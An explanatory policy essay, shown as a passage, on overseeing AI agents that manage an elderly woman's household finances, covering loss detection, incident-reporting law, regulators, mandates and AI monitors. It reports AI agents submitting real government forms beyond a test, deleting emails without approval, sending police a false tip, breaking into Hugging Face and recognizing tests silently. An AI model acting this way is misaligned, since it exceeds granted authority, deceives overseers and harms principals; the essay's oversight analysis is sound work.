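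In a more recent case, Anthropic told an AI agent to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the agent found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It filed one visa application in May and 19 in August (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The department processed none of them. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, about four months after the first application.

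The agent in that test had no customers, and neither of the other cases involved software spending people's money. The three cases show how a fault can spread or recur, but not how often household agents will have one.

### Losses too small to notice

A shared fault can also harm everyone a little. Suppose an agent costs each of a million principals $2 a month by choosing slightly overpriced groceries. Together they lose $24 million a year.

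The woman would have trouble detecting this even if she could still read her statements, because her spending varies from month to month for ordinary reasons. Assume that it has a standard deviation of $100, that each month is independent of the others, and that somebody knows exactly what she would spend on average without the fault. After *n* months, the standard error of her average spending is $100 ÷ √n. For the $2 loss to stand two standard errors from zero, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, she would need

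**n = (2 × $100 ÷ $2)² = 10,000 months**

or about 833 years of statements. In practice she would need even more, because nobody knows exactly what she would otherwise have spent.

Her son could find the overcharge much sooner by checking the price of each item, but an extra $2 is unlikely to make him suspicious enough to do so.

### Comparing accounts

A provider can find the same loss within a month by comparing groups of accounts. Suppose a million accounts use the faulty version of the agent and another million use a sound one. The standard error of the difference in their average spending is

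**$100 × √(1/1,000,000 + 1/1,000,000) ≈ $0.14**

The $2 loss is about 14 standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Even with only 20,000 accounts in each group, the loss would reach two standard errors within a month.

The calculation assumes that the groups differ only in the version they use, which the provider can arrange by assigning accounts at random. It also assumes that accounts vary independently and that spending differs between households by no more than $100. The last assumption is unrealistic. If the standard deviation between households were $1,000, the loss would be only about 1.4 standard errors, which would be easy to dismiss.

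The provider can avoid this problem by measuring how much each account's spending changed after the update. If each household's monthly spending has a standard deviation of $100 around its own average, the change from one month to the next has a standard deviation of about $141. The $2 loss is then ten standard errors, no matter how much richer some households are than others.

The comparison also needs a group without the fault. If every account receives the update on the same day, the provider can only compare spending before and after. For a household that spends $3,000 a month, inflation of 3% a year adds about $7 to the next month's spending, more than three times the loss. A provider that wants to detect small losses should therefore release an update to a random sample of its accounts first.

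A fault present from the start is harder to find this way, because no group of the provider's customers has ever been free of it. A regulator could compare customers of different providers, but those customers may also differ in age, income and health.

A difference in spending does not show that anyone did wrong, either. One group might spend $2 more because the new version buys better vegetables.

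### Testing and correcting every copy

An AI agent can be tested with staged cases, such as an invented principal who wants the cheapest groceries. If the agent chooses badly in 3% of such cases, 100 independent tests have a 95% chance of catching at least one bad choice. The result applies to every account that uses the same version with similar instructions, whereas testing one daughter with power of attorney would reveal very little about others who hold it.

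But testers find only the faults that their test cases can trigger. The visa applications began when a practice form failed to load, so a test in which the form always loaded would have missed the problem. A model may also recognize that it is being tested, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did without saying so.

Once the provider understands the fault, it can correct every copy in a single update, whereas in England the Court of Protection has to remove human agents one at a time.

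A correction is also an update that reaches everyone, so it needs the same gradual release. It does not refund anyone either, so if the woman has lost $24 after a year, somebody has to work out from old records that she is owed it.

### Who has the data and a reason to use it

The provider has the data for these comparisons and is the company best placed to detect the loss, but its incentives depend on where the $2 goes. If a bug wastes the money, the provider gains nothing and has some reason to fix it. If sellers pay the money back to the provider as commissions, it earns up to $2 million a month.

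Even an honest provider may hesitate to run the comparison, because it would then have to explain any awkward result. Hoefer describes a similar problem with candid incident reports, which set out what failed and when engineers knew. Such a report is useful to anyone preventing the next incident, but also to a plaintiff or prosecutor.

A large bank could compare customers who use an agent with customers who don't. But the bank may not know which payments an agent made, and people who choose to use an agent might spend differently from other customers even without one.

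Relatives have the strongest personal reason to protect the principal, but they usually see only one account. Even if a court gave the woman's son standing to challenge the agent, he could not detect the loss from her bank balance in his lifetime.

That leaves regulators, who earn no commissions and can compel several providers to hand over data. Whether they learn of such a loss depends on what companies must report and what regulators think to ask.

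### What companies must report

According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no US federal law clearly requires companies to report that an AI agent has escaped its controls. The main reporting duties come from the states. California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. They have 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

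Most of the incidents the law covers involve death or injury. A purely financial loss can qualify if a model acting without meaningful human oversight does something that would be theft if a person did it, but the loss must exceed $1 billion and arise from a single incident. The grocery overcharge would not qualify, because choosing overpriced groceries is not theft and, at $24 million a year, the losses would take nearly 42 years to reach $1 billion. A fault that made agents steal slightly more than $1,000 from each of a million people would cross the threshold.

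The law also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but only those that meet the same definition. Companies' reports are exempt from public records requests. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the consequences of such reports are unclear. From 2027, California must publish an anonymized annual summary.

The EU requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to its AI Office without undue delay. Under the European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk AI systems, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment, according to the law firm Freshfields. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, explains that the seriousness of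 harm to property depends partly on its economic impact and permanence under the draft. It is unclear whether a million losses of $24 would count as one serious harm or as a million trivial ones.

The guidance has a separate category, "widespread infringement," for breaches of EU law that harm people's collective interests across borders. This category is closer to the grocery case, but a poor choice of groceries may not breach EU law.

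Experts disagree about how the EU reporting duty applies even to conspicuous incidents. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that OpenAI's agents' break-in at Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Would it cover the $2 loss? |
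|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Mainly death, injury or a loss above $1 billion | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | No |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | No |
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful models | A "serious incident" | Without undue delay | Probably not |
| White House statement, October 2026 | Incidents involving a company's models | Immediately | Unclear |
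| US federal guidance, October 2026 | An agent's uninstructed actions compromise its operator's controls | Voluntary | No, if the agent stayed within its permissions |

The White House issued its statement after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications. Officials called notification "not optional," but Curi and colleagues found that the officials had not said what would happen to a company that failed to comply. In November, officials from the same White House task force urged agencies to cap liability for 12 months or longer to encourage companies to report more cybersecurity incidents, according to 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a Chinese news item that relies on an unnamed official.

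In the federal guidance, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies ask companies to share near-misses as well as incidents. Hoefer argues that pooled reports can show which failures recur and which safeguards catch them. This allows comparison across companies, but only of events that somebody has already recognized as failures.

Most reporting deadlines also start only when the company discovers the incident, so a provider that never detected the grocery overcharge would have no deadline to meet. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July. Anthropic did not detect it until late September and told the police in early October.

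### What regulators have demanded

Regulators can ask for information without waiting for a report. On October 14, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sent Anthropic and OpenAI subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that they cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, which are part of an investigation that began in the summer.

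On October 26 the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Curi (2026) adds in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

The FTC's powers suit small losses better than the reporting laws do, because the agency can investigate unfair or deceptive conduct, including how companies charge for their services, even when there are no deaths or billion-dollar losses. Secretly steering principals toward sellers who pay the provider might well count as such conduct. But documents about safety incidents describe faults that a company already knows about, so to find the grocery overcharge, the FTC would have to ask for spending data from accounts on different versions of the agent.

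The EU's AI Office has sent its own requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The answers might show whether either company compares its customers' accounts at all.

Outside auditors could also run such comparisons. In December, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. The commitments are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Whether they look at household spending will depend on what the companies hire them to examine.

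The FTC's power to order companies to provide information for a market study fits the problem more closely, and the FTC can use it without suspecting any of them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it ordered seven chatbot makers to explain how they measure, test and monitor their products' effects on children, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025). A similar study of household agents could require each provider to compare accounts before and after its updates and to run the same staged purchases. But these studies can take years (Claims Journal, 2025), and providers would probably have replaced the agents several times before the results came out.

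## Setting the authority, the monitor and the means of stopping the agent

The 82-year-old woman would need protection long before an FTC study of household agents finished, even if it opened tomorrow. Much of that protection depends on what her family decides when the agent starts work: how it should make choices, what it may do alone, who checks it and who can stop it. People who draft powers of attorney have faced the same questions for decades, and the Uniform Power of Attorney Act sets defaults for most of them. Whitton explains the reasons for those defaults, but she was the reporter for the committee that drafted the act, so she is not a neutral observer.

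Suppose the woman and her son write a mandate, a page of instructions and limits, on the day she first gives the agent access, while she can still understand a bank statement.

### How the agent should decide

Under section 114 of the act, an agent must follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as the agent actually knows them, and must otherwise act in her best interest. A power of attorney cannot waive this duty. The drafters put expectations first to preserve the principal's say over her own life. For example, a woman who has always paid extra for meat from the local butcher can keep eating it after she has forgotten why she preferred it.

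The agent of an incapacitated principal has nobody to give it orders, and Boxx calls such an agent "uniquely directionless." An AI agent is in the same position when its principal has stopped giving instructions. The woman's last instruction was to keep the household running, which does not settle what to do when her insurer raises its price by 30%. The agent could renew, switch or buy less cover. Waiting for a new instruction is also a decision, and it may leave the house uninsured. Whatever the agent does, it acts on its own judgment of what she would want.

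Her past payments are an unreliable guide, since she may have kept paying for a magazine she meant to cancel. The agent should give more weight to the preferences listed in the mandate than to her purchase history. When Boxx wrote in 2001, California and Missouri required agents to stay in contact with the principal if possible, and otherwise with people who might know her intentions. An AI agent that cannot reach the principal can likewise ask the son.

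Boxx would let an agent depart from the principal's wishes when following them could harm her. If she badly wants to live at home, the agent should keep her there even if a supervised facility would be cheaper, as long as home is safe and she can afford it. But the agent should invest her savings prudently, even if she used to love speculative shares. This is a sensible rule for a daughter who knows her mother well. An AI agent with the same discretion might also overrule harmless preferences without anyone noticing. It would be safer to let the agent hold back when a wish looks harmful, but require it to ask the son what to do instead.

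Under the act, an agent who takes proper care of the principal's interests is not liable merely because the agent also benefits. In the 2002 survey, 84% of lawyers favored such a rule. Most agents are relatives, who may own property with the principal or expect to inherit from her. A daughter who lives with her mother benefits when she has the roof repaired, and it would be absurd to punish her for it. A provider can avoid the conflict of interest by turning down commissions, so the mandate should hold it to the stricter rule.

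A human agent generally has the power to act but no duty to use it, and Boxx thinks most clients don't realize this. Carolyn Dessin, a law professor, has proposed making agents who accept the role liable if they fail to protect an incapacitated principal's property. The woman's mandate could fill this gap by requiring the AI agent to pay every regular bill on time or tell her son the same day why it has not.

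### Which powers to withhold

Some powers can use up a principal's property or change who inherits it. Under section 201, an agent has these powers only if the document expressly grants them. They include making gifts, changing a trust, naming a new beneficiary, giving up the principal's right to property and delegating the agent's authority to someone else. According to Whitton, the requirement should prompt the principal and her lawyer to consider each power separately. An agent who is not the principal's spouse, ancestor or descendant also needs permission in the document to use their authority for personal gain.

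Most of these restrictions suit an AI agent with little change. Delegation matters because an AI agent may pass part of a job to other agents, which may not have the same limits. It could also matter for the son if he later holds his mother's power of attorney and uses software to carry it out. A court would probably treat the software as his tool, but an express power to delegate would remove some doubt.

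Limits that are too tight also cause harm. If a power of attorney is too narrow, the family may need a guardianship after all. A ban on gifts protects the principal's savings, but she may later need to give some away to qualify for Medicaid, the public program that pays for the long-term care of people with few assets.

The usual drawback of a tight limit on the woman's AI agent is that her son has to answer an extra question. Suppose 40 of the agent's 600 payments a year are above $200 and 12 are above $400. With a limit of $200, he would have to approve a payment about every nine days, and might soon stop reading the requests. With a limit of $400, he would approve one a month. The mandate also needs a monthly limit, because an agent that makes 50 payments a month could spend $20,000 without any single payment exceeding $400.

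A written limit may not restrain a human agent or an AI agent. Whitton cites a warning that even a clear ban on gifts cannot stop a dishonest agent from taking the principal's property. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe a security researcher at Meta who told her AI agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for her approval. She reported in February 2026 that it had deleted emails from her inbox anyway.

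Withholding the access itself is better. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) points out that software usually reaches a bank or shop through an interface that the other company controls, and can do only what that interface allows. So an AI agent connected only to a household account cannot reach the savings, whereas a daughter with a broad power of attorney can walk into the bank and ask for them. But some agents operate a computer's screen and keyboard directly, and if the woman gives such an agent her banking password, it can do whatever she could do online.

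### Starting while the principal can still judge

In the 2002 survey, 61% of lawyers said that clients preferred a power of attorney that took effect immediately, while 23% said that clients preferred a springing power, which usually takes effect at incapacity. A springing power keeps the agent from stealing before it takes effect, because the agent has no access until then. Whitton nevertheless sees strong reasons to start early. The principal can then watch the agent work, explain what she wants and choose someone else if she is dissatisfied.

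These reasons apply at least as strongly to an AI agent. Desai and Riedl propose that agents explain irreversible actions before taking them. In one of their examples, an assistant has to get an urgent document to another city by 9 a.m. and picks a $150 courier over a $75 postal service. If an AI agent gave its reasons before paying, the user could say the cheaper service would do.

The woman's agent could work this way for its first three months, in which it would make about 150 payments. If she or her son checks them all and finds nothing wrong, its rate of bad choices is probably below 2%. But those months may not include rare decisions, such as renewing her insurance or dealing with a broken refrigerator, so her son should stage a few and ask her what she would choose.

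The son should also keep his mother's answers to the staged decisions. After an AI agent does well in a trial, its provider may replace the model within a year, whereas a human agent would still be the same person. The son can then give the new model the same decisions and compare its choices with his mother's, even if she can no longer judge them herself. If the agent had started only after she lost capacity, he would have no answers to compare.

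### Who checks the agent

A principal can appoint two or more human agents and require them to agree. This makes theft harder, but the agents may reach a deadlock that only a guardianship can break, and banks may want proof that all the agents agreed. Alternatively, she can give a third person the power to demand accountings, dismiss the agent or name a successor. Whitton doubts that many people will find this useful, because most principals struggle to find even one trustworthy person, and anyone they trusted as a monitor would probably have been their first choice as agent.

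An AI agent eases that shortage because it does the routine work, which leaves the trusted relative free to check it. The woman's son may not have time to make 600 payments a year, but he can check one or two a month.

If the son does nothing, other people need a way to intervene. Section 116 of the act lets these nine groups ask a court to review a human agent's conduct:

- the principal or the agent
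- a guardian, conservator or other fiduciary for the principal
- anyone authorized to make her health-care decisions
- her spouse, parent or descendant
- anyone who would be presumed to inherit from her
- anyone who would receive property or a benefit at her death, or who benefits from a trust she created and has a financial interest in her estate
- a government agency with authority to protect her welfare
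- her caregiver, or anyone else who shows sufficient interest in her welfare
- anyone asked to accept the power of attorney, such as a bank

The list is long because the only person who notices a problem may be a cleaner or a bank clerk. A provider could accept reports from the same groups. A care worker who saw boxes piling up in the hall would have no right to read the woman's log, but her report would require the provider to review the account and contact the son.

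Letting so many people bring a case could also make the woman's life miserable. California and Washington have let principals exclude particular people from doing so. Under the act, a court must dismiss a petition if the principal asks it to, unless it finds that she lacks the capacity to revoke the agent's authority. Her son should not be able to overrule her while she is capable. If she wants to give $500 to her choir, she may be using her money as she wishes. Dessin criticizes many legal definitions of financial abuse for assuming that people should keep all their assets for themselves, and would instead ask whether someone misused the assets without the owner's consent.

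### Whether a second AI system could be the monitor

Companies already assign some AI agents to supervise others. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, FedEx has separate manager, audit and worker agents, and Uber uses a supervisor agent to manage specialized ones. For the woman, a second AI system could compare every payment with the mandate, however many there were. Whether it would catch the first system's errors depends on their source.

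Suppose her agent chooses badly in 5% of its 600 payments, or 30 a year, and the second system catches 90% of bad choices. If the two err independently, three bad payments a year get through. Now suppose that half of the bad choices come from a misunderstanding that both systems share, and that the second system never catches these. The number that gets through is

**15 + 15 × 10% = 16.5**

The second system still prevents almost half of the bad payments, but it lets through more than five times as many as the family would expect.

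A monitor from a different company may avoid some of the agent's errors, but not those that come from the mandate. If the mandate is vague about insurance, any system that relies on it may approve an overpriced policy. Her son would recognize the mistake because he knows his mother. A second AI system can therefore reduce the number of payments he needs to review, but it should not replace him. It should also be able to hold payments but not make them, so that it cannot spend her money.

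### Whether to require official supervision

The best argument for involving the state is that a family may have nobody suitable. Dessin has proposed that agents under a power of attorney register with a court, file regular accountings once the principal is incapacitated, and file a final one after the principal dies. Boxx lists other proposals, including a waiting period before an agent can use the power, notice to a third party of large transactions, and a bond, which could compensate the principal for a theft. *It's Not OK, Boomer* (Mann, 2023) also discusses how to prevent this kind of abuse.

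Whitton objects that Dessin did not weigh her proposals against the principal's privacy, the strain on courts and the risk that fewer people would use powers of attorney. Boxx accepts that oversight is probably the best way to prevent abuse, but notes that abuse also happens under guardianship, where courts supervise closely. She would put more effort into telling honest agents what their duties are. David English and Kimberly Wolff, who surveyed lawyers in 1996, warned that burdensome rules would lead people to choose other arrangements, which might be easier to abuse.

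Something like this happened in Arizona after the state introduced severe but vague penalties for agents who failed to act solely for the principal's benefit. Many lawyers became reluctant to recommend powers of attorney, and Boxx reports that they turned to trusts, which are more expensive. A family that finds a supervised AI agent too much trouble can switch even more easily, by giving a general-purpose agent the mother's banking password.

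The objection about cost is weaker for AI agents, since software can produce its own accountings. A register would also be cheaper if it listed providers instead of households. The draft AI AGENT Act would have providers register with the FTC, which would keep a list of those that met basic privacy and security standards. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that the draft also calls for technical standards for verifying what a user has authorized, but would not require registered companies to adopt them.

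The stronger case is for registering providers and letting someone the principal chose supervise each household's agent. An official could check whether a provider takes commissions from insurers, but would not know what each principal wanted. An isolated principal would still have no monitor, so she might need a paid one, or an agent with much narrower authority.

### How to stop the agent

A principal with capacity can revoke a power of attorney, but the agent may still be able to use it at any bank that has not heard about the revocation. To encourage banks to accept these documents, section 119 of the act generally protects a bank that accepts one in good faith without knowing that it has ended.

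An AI agent can also keep its access after someone tells it to stop. Shops may have saved the woman's card, and other agents may still be working on tasks the agent gave them. Her son needs to cancel the agent's access at the bank and at each shop, so he should keep a list of where it has access. Genasci Smith and colleagues recommend credentials that expire quickly, cover only one task and can be revoked immediately.

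Access that expires also protects the woman if her son forgets about the agent. Her electricity and other essential bills must still be paid when it lapses, so the bank should pay them automatically, without the agent. The son could renew the agent's access every 90 days, after reviewing five recent payments so that he does not renew it out of habit.

Under section 118, a human agent who resigns after the principal has lost capacity must notify someone who can act, such as a guardian, co-agent or successor or, if none exists, the principal's caregiver or a government agency. A provider that shuts down its AI service would probably email the customer, but in the woman's case only the agent reads her email, so the provider should also notify her son.

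### When a bank or shop refuses to deal with the agent

Under section 120, a bank can refuse a power of attorney if it believes in good faith that the document is invalid or the agent lacks authority. It can also refuse if it has reported suspected abuse by the agent to adult protective services, or knows that someone else has. Whitton thinks this may be the only effective way to stop an agent who has real authority and is using it for the wrong purpose. The bank does not have to investigate every transaction.

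Needless refusals are a much more common complaint. In the 2002 survey, 63% of lawyers reported occasional trouble getting someone to accept an agent's authority, and another 17% reported frequent trouble. Some caution is understandable. In an Illinois case, the court held a bank responsible after a nephew used a forged power of attorney to withdraw all of his aunt's assets. Illinois later changed its law to protect banks that rely in good faith on a document that appears genuine. The act tries to discourage needless refusals by letting a court order the bank to accept the document and pay the other side's legal costs. But if the principal has already lost capacity, lawyers generally find it quicker to seek a guardianship than to sue the bank.

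Before a bank can check an AI agent's authority, it has to know that it is dealing with an agent. Genasci Smith and colleagues explain that an agent using its principal's login looks like the principal, so the bank cannot refuse a request for exceeding the agent's authority. They want banks and shops to be able to verify who the user is, which company controls the agent and what the user has authorized.

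Shops could also use that information to block agents for commercial reasons. Amazon accused Perplexity, an AI company, of concealing its shopping agent on Amazon's site, and has obtained a preliminary court order against the company. Desai and Riedl favor disclosure because it lets a business decide whether to deal with AI agents. But the woman may have nothing to eat if her usual grocer rejects her agent.

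Section 120 connects a refusal based on suspected abuse to a report, so that someone may look into the case. A bank that blocks an AI agent's payment should similarly tell the person named in the mandate. Otherwise the agent may try again with another card, and the son will never know that the bank was suspicious.

### Who pays for the damage

Since an AI agent owns nothing, someone else has to pay for the harm it does. Desai and Riedl oppose treating software as a legal person because companies could use that status to avoid liability. After Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument.

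Genasci Smith and colleagues agree that software cannot pay. They want Congress to impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy agents, beginning with fields such as finance and health care. Those companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, avoid steering users against their own interests, use a user's data only for the task unless the user consents to more, and get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions. The duty would apply only while the agent was using authority the user had given it.

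Desai and Riedl put more trust in engineering. They use agency law to identify harms that developers should prevent, and would have companies train models to be loyal as well as helpful. Helpfulness is not enough, because a helpful agent can still buy from a seller that pays its provider. They also note that OpenAI's published rules for its models, as of February 2025, put instructions from the companies behind a product above the user's.

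The disagreement is partly about whether companies will build in protections without a legal duty. Desai and Riedl point to the strong incentives online businesses already have to verify customers and prevent abuse. Genasci Smith and colleagues reply, in effect, that companies often leave out optional protections. Their example is a widely used standard for connecting AI agents to other software. The standard makes authorization checks optional, and developers have implemented it unevenly.

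For harm to third parties, Desai and Riedl suggest that product liability, the law on defective products, may be a better fit than agency law. They acknowledge that software companies have often been able to disclaim liability. If courts extended product liability to a user's own losses, it would cover different cases from a duty of loyalty:

| What went wrong | Product liability | Duty of loyalty |
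|---|---|---|
| The agent pays $450 instead of $425 because its provider has a deal with the seller | Uncertain, since the product worked as the company intended | Likely to apply |
| The agent misreads an insurance policy | May apply if a better design would have prevented the error | Unlikely to apply, since nobody put another interest first |
| The agent pays a convincing swindler | May apply if the provider left out a standard defense | Unlikely to apply |

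The woman would need both kinds of protection, and neither would help much with a loss of $25. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that private lawsuits alone could enforce loyalty, because users can't see most breaches and each person loses too little to sue. They would also require companies to report unauthorized actions and financial harm to the FTC.

A credit card may be more useful than a court for small losses. Desai and Riedl describe a reporter whose AI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking him. His card company notified him of the purchase, so he could have tried to cancel it or dispute the charge. The woman's card alerts should go to her son, though a dispute may fail if the payment was within the limits she approved.

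### A mandate for the woman's agent

The mandate below would work alongside a durable power of attorney that takes effect immediately. The power of attorney names her son as her human agent and expressly allows him to delegate tasks to software. Her niece can demand an accounting from him, because he needs checking too. The amounts are examples, and a lawyer in her state should review both documents.

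| Subject | The woman's instructions |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep my household running. Pay every regular bill on time, or tell my son the same day why you have not. |
| My wishes | Buy the cheapest home insurance that would pay to rebuild the house. Buy meat from the local butcher. Cancel the magazine. |
| When you don't know my wishes | Do what is best for me. If the choice could cost me more than $100 a year, ask my son. |
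| Money | Use only the household account, which the bank tops up to $3,300 each month. You have no access to my savings. |
| Ask my son first | Any payment above $400, a new payee, changed bank details, or a contract with a penalty for leaving early. |
| Do not do | Make gifts or loans, change a beneficiary, open an account, or pass your authority to another agent. My son can arrange gifts I ask for. |
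| First three months | Explain each payment to me before you make it. My son will record my answers and test you on some rare decisions. |
| Monitors | My son, or my niece if he does not answer within two days. A second AI system from another company may hold a payment and alert them, but may not make one. |
| My right to decide | If I can explain a choice and still want it, my son may not overrule me. If he doubts my capacity, he should arrange an assessment. |
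| Stopping | My son or niece may end your access at any time. It expires every 90 days unless one of them has reviewed five payments. The bank pays my electricity, water and property tax without you. |
| Putting things right | Card alerts and notices from the provider go to my son. The provider has agreed in writing to take no commissions on my purchases and to refund any payment outside these limits. |
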